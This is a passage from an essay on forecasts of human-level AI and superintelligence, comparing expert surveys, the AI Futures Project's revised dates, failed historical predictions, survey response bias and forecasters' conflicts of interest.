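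| AI Futures Project | AI can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Christiano | AI is much better than people at almost everything | 1 in 3 chance by November 2027 |
| Patel | AI equals the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Metaculus | One system passes a fixed list of tests | October 2032 |
| Greenblatt | AI beats all humans at any job | About 2033 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
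| FRI's experts | AI outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts respondents | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2098 |

Definitions explain only part of the disagreement. Kokotajlo recently debated Ege Erdil, an AI researcher who doubts that progress will be so fast. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo sees a more than 50 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20 per cent. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040.

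Researchers disagree about whether AGI already exists. The news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in October 2026, defining AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it wasn't trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed. But 52.4 per cent thought it would require a fundamental breakthrough. According to Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, 69.6 per cent thought superintelligence would require one. Anyone who thinks a breakthrough is needed has good reason to distrust dates that come from extending a trend, because the timing of breakthroughs is hard to predict.

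The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by a large international group of experts under Yoshua Bengio, describes plausible paths to 2030 in which AI progress slows or levels off, continues at its current rate, or speeds up dramatically if AI begins to accelerate AI research.

### Forecasts that came too early

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be capable of doing any work a man can do. In 1985 machines couldn't reliably recognise a cat in a photograph. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell had predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer first beat the reigning champion in a match in 1997, about thirty years later than they predicted.

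Good's ultraintelligent machine did not arrive in the twentieth century. Vinge wrote in 1993 that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but 2023 passed without superhuman intelligence. He added that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030, a wider range that still has a few years left.

These predictions are famous partly because they failed so badly, so they aren't a fair sample of expert forecasts. They do show that leading experts can be confident and wrong by decades. Today's forecasters have measurements that Simon lacked, such as METR's time horizons, but a measured trend can still stop holding, as von Foerster's population curve did.

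The AI Futures Project has changed its own dates several times. When it released its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had already moved from 2027 to 2028. Scott Alexander, a co-author, called the scenario something like an 80th-percentile fast outcome in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, and the other members had later medians. In December 2025 the group released a new model, described in *AI Futures Model* (2025), that put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Its representative dates were May 2031 for automated coding and July 2034 for superintelligence (Isshiki 2026, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*).

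Some news articles presented this as a retreat from 2027. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, objected that the articles had compared an old most-likely year with new medians. The two measures can differ. If someone gives 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every other year less, 2027 is the most likely year, even though the event will probably come later. Still, readers can easily misunderstand this when a scenario has a year in its title.

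AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier again, changing Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An Automated Coder is an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier still, and the November update followed.

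The December model had given later dates largely because the forecasters assumed that AI would speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. METR later measured roughly this effect at Anthropic and found it larger than they had expected, which gave them a specific reason to change their minds. Their dates depend heavily on this effect, which METR could estimate only roughly.

### Forecasts that came too late

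Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, wanted to show that most experts did not share Bostrom's worries. In 2016 he sent a survey to 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and 80 replied. He gave them Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when they thought people would achieve it:

- in the next 10 years: 0 per cent
- in 10 to 25 years: 7.5 per cent
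- in more than 25 years: 67.5 per cent
- never: 25 per cent

Etzioni added the last two figures together and reported in *MIT Technology Review* that 92.5 per cent of respondents considered superintelligence beyond the foreseeable horizon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that a survey about timing doesn't show whether experts see a danger, and that "more than 25 years" isn't the same as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

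They were right on both points. People who expected superintelligence in 2042 and people who expected it in 2400 would both have chosen "more than 25 years", and Bostrom had never claimed that it was near. But Etzioni's respondents were right about the first ten years, which ended in 2026 without a superintelligence. Nobody can confirm the majority's answer of "more than 25 years" before 2041, although an earlier superintelligence would refute it.

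People who doubt rapid AI progress have done worse on shorter-term forecasts. In a 2022 FRI tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 per cent. OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-medal-level results in July 2025. FRI says in a 2026 report that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress.

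People who worry about fast progress have underestimated it too. Mowshowitz recalls that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, while METR's main estimate for Anthropic was 1.9. METR would not be surprised by 1.3, however, so Greenblatt may yet prove nearly right. Kokotajlo had given about a 4 per cent chance that benchmark trends and other signs of progress would speed up as they did. Alexander considers Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario of the next five years remarkably accurate, but the errors he lists include predicting American limits on chip exports to China and AI that beats people at the board game Diplomacy later than they came. Christiano says the most obvious fault in his past forecasts is that they predicted slower progress than occurred.

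The AI Impacts surveys may have the same fault. A good forecast should be about as likely to move later as earlier when new evidence comes in, but the forecast date for HLMI has moved earlier three times in a row. Three independent moves, each equally likely to go either way, would all be earlier one time in eight, so the direction alone is weak evidence. The size of the change is stronger evidence. The forecast wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 18 years at the end of 2024, although only about eight years had passed.

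A milestone that arrives before its median forecast date doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong. About half of all milestones should arrive early, so a forecaster has a problem only if nearly all of them do. In the 2023 survey, for example, respondents gave AI at least an even chance of being able to download and fine-tune a language model on its own by 2028. Chen and colleagues' agents did something close to this in 2026, when they trained small models with methods they had chosen themselves.

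Naam argues that recent forecasts err in the other direction and predict progress that is too fast, because the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents can complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than in the *AI 2027* scenario. The AI Futures Project, using an estimate from METR, calculates that AI's speedup of research is about five months ahead of the scenario. Both can be right, because the scenario can underestimate the speed of research at one company and overestimate how reliably agents finish real tasks.

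The wider record is similar. Forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress in mathematics and on benchmarks, where a computer can score the answers, while the worst early forecasts were about machines doing any work a human can do. The recent mistakes are therefore a good reason to expect AI to improve quickly at the scorable parts of AI research, but a weaker reason to expect it to do every human task sooner.

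### Who answers and who gains

The people who respond to surveys about human-level AI may be the ones most interested in it. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) notes that only 29 of the 170 people who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey were among the field's most cited researchers. The largest group, 72 people, had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, and that group also had the highest response rate.

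Forecast dates can depend on which experts are surveyed. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. The median respondent thought there was a 50 per cent chance that, within 25 years, AI could automate 90 per cent of the tasks people are paid to do. People at one of the conferences, which was on human-level AI, gave earlier dates than the others and were less uncertain about them.

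AI Impacts avoids that problem by inviting everyone who published in the chosen venues, but most of them don't answer. The response rate fell from 21 per cent in 2016 to 15 per cent in 2023 and 10 per cent in the latest survey. A reader's comment below *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) suggests that researchers who aren't worried about AI may never open the survey. *Thousands of AI Authors* found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring about the makeup of the sample but doesn't show whether researchers with different opinions were equally likely to respond.

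A low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Suppose 10 per cent of the invited researchers reply, and half of those expect HLMI before some date. Of everyone invited, 5 per cent are then known to expect it by that date and 5 per cent are known not to, so the true share could be anywhere from 5 to 95 per cent. The extremes are very unlikely, because they would require everyone who didn't reply to hold the same view.

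The bias could also make the dates too late. Researchers at the leading AI companies have used models that nobody outside their companies has seen. They publish less in these venues than they used to, so they are probably underrepresented, according to the survey paper.

They also have more to gain, because a forecast of superintelligence within a few years helps a company justify its spending and attract investors. Such a forecast can also invite regulation, so an early date isn't always in a company's interest. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and says he speaks only for himself. He wants AI companies to slow down, which would cost them money, but if the public took his warnings seriously, it would also value his research centre's work more. A member of the team behind *AI 2027* works for a venture firm that invested early in Anthropic.

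Critics also have interests at stake. Etzioni ran an AI institute, and public fear of superintelligence could have led to restrictions on its work. Erdil co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, so he could benefit if customers expected faster progress than he predicts.

Forecasters' interests don't predict their errors very well. METR's staff and Greenblatt work for organisations that matter more if AI progress speeds up, yet they expected less acceleration than METR measured. A conflict of interest is a good reason to check a forecaster's evidence and past record, but not to assume that the forecast is wrong.

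### What so wide a spread can support

Credible forecasts of roughly human-level AI range from the next few years to the second half of the century, so it is unreasonable to plan around a single year. It would be equally unreasonable to treat superintelligence before 2029 as impossible, since Erdil, the sceptic in the debate with Kokotajlo, gives something close to it a 1 in 5 chance. The two agreed that their probabilities weren't hugely different and that people need a workable plan in either case.

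The spread of forecasts also doesn't support Harris's "inevitably". FRI's median expert gives a 20 per cent chance that its panel won't recognise AGI this century, and nearly 4 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll thought AGI was impossible. These doubts are much smaller than the doubts about timing.

Two forecasts that rely on the same study are weaker evidence than two forecasts with separate sources. In November 2026, Christiano and the AI Futures Project both moved towards earlier dates, and both cited METR's study of Anthropic. If that study overstates the acceleration, both forecasts are too early for the same reason.

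A single outcome can't show whether Kokotajlo or Erdil is the better forecaster. Suppose Kokotajlo's probability of an explosion before 2029 is exactly 50 per cent, Erdil's is 20 per cent, and we start with equal trust in both. If no explosion happens, our trust in Erdil should rise from 50 to about 62 per cent, because he gave that outcome 80 per cent and Kokotajlo gave it 50 per cent. If an explosion does happen, our trust in Kokotajlo should rise to about 71 per cent. If companies slow down on purpose, as Christiano wants them to, even this limited test will be unfair, because the AI Futures Project's forecasts assume that they don't.
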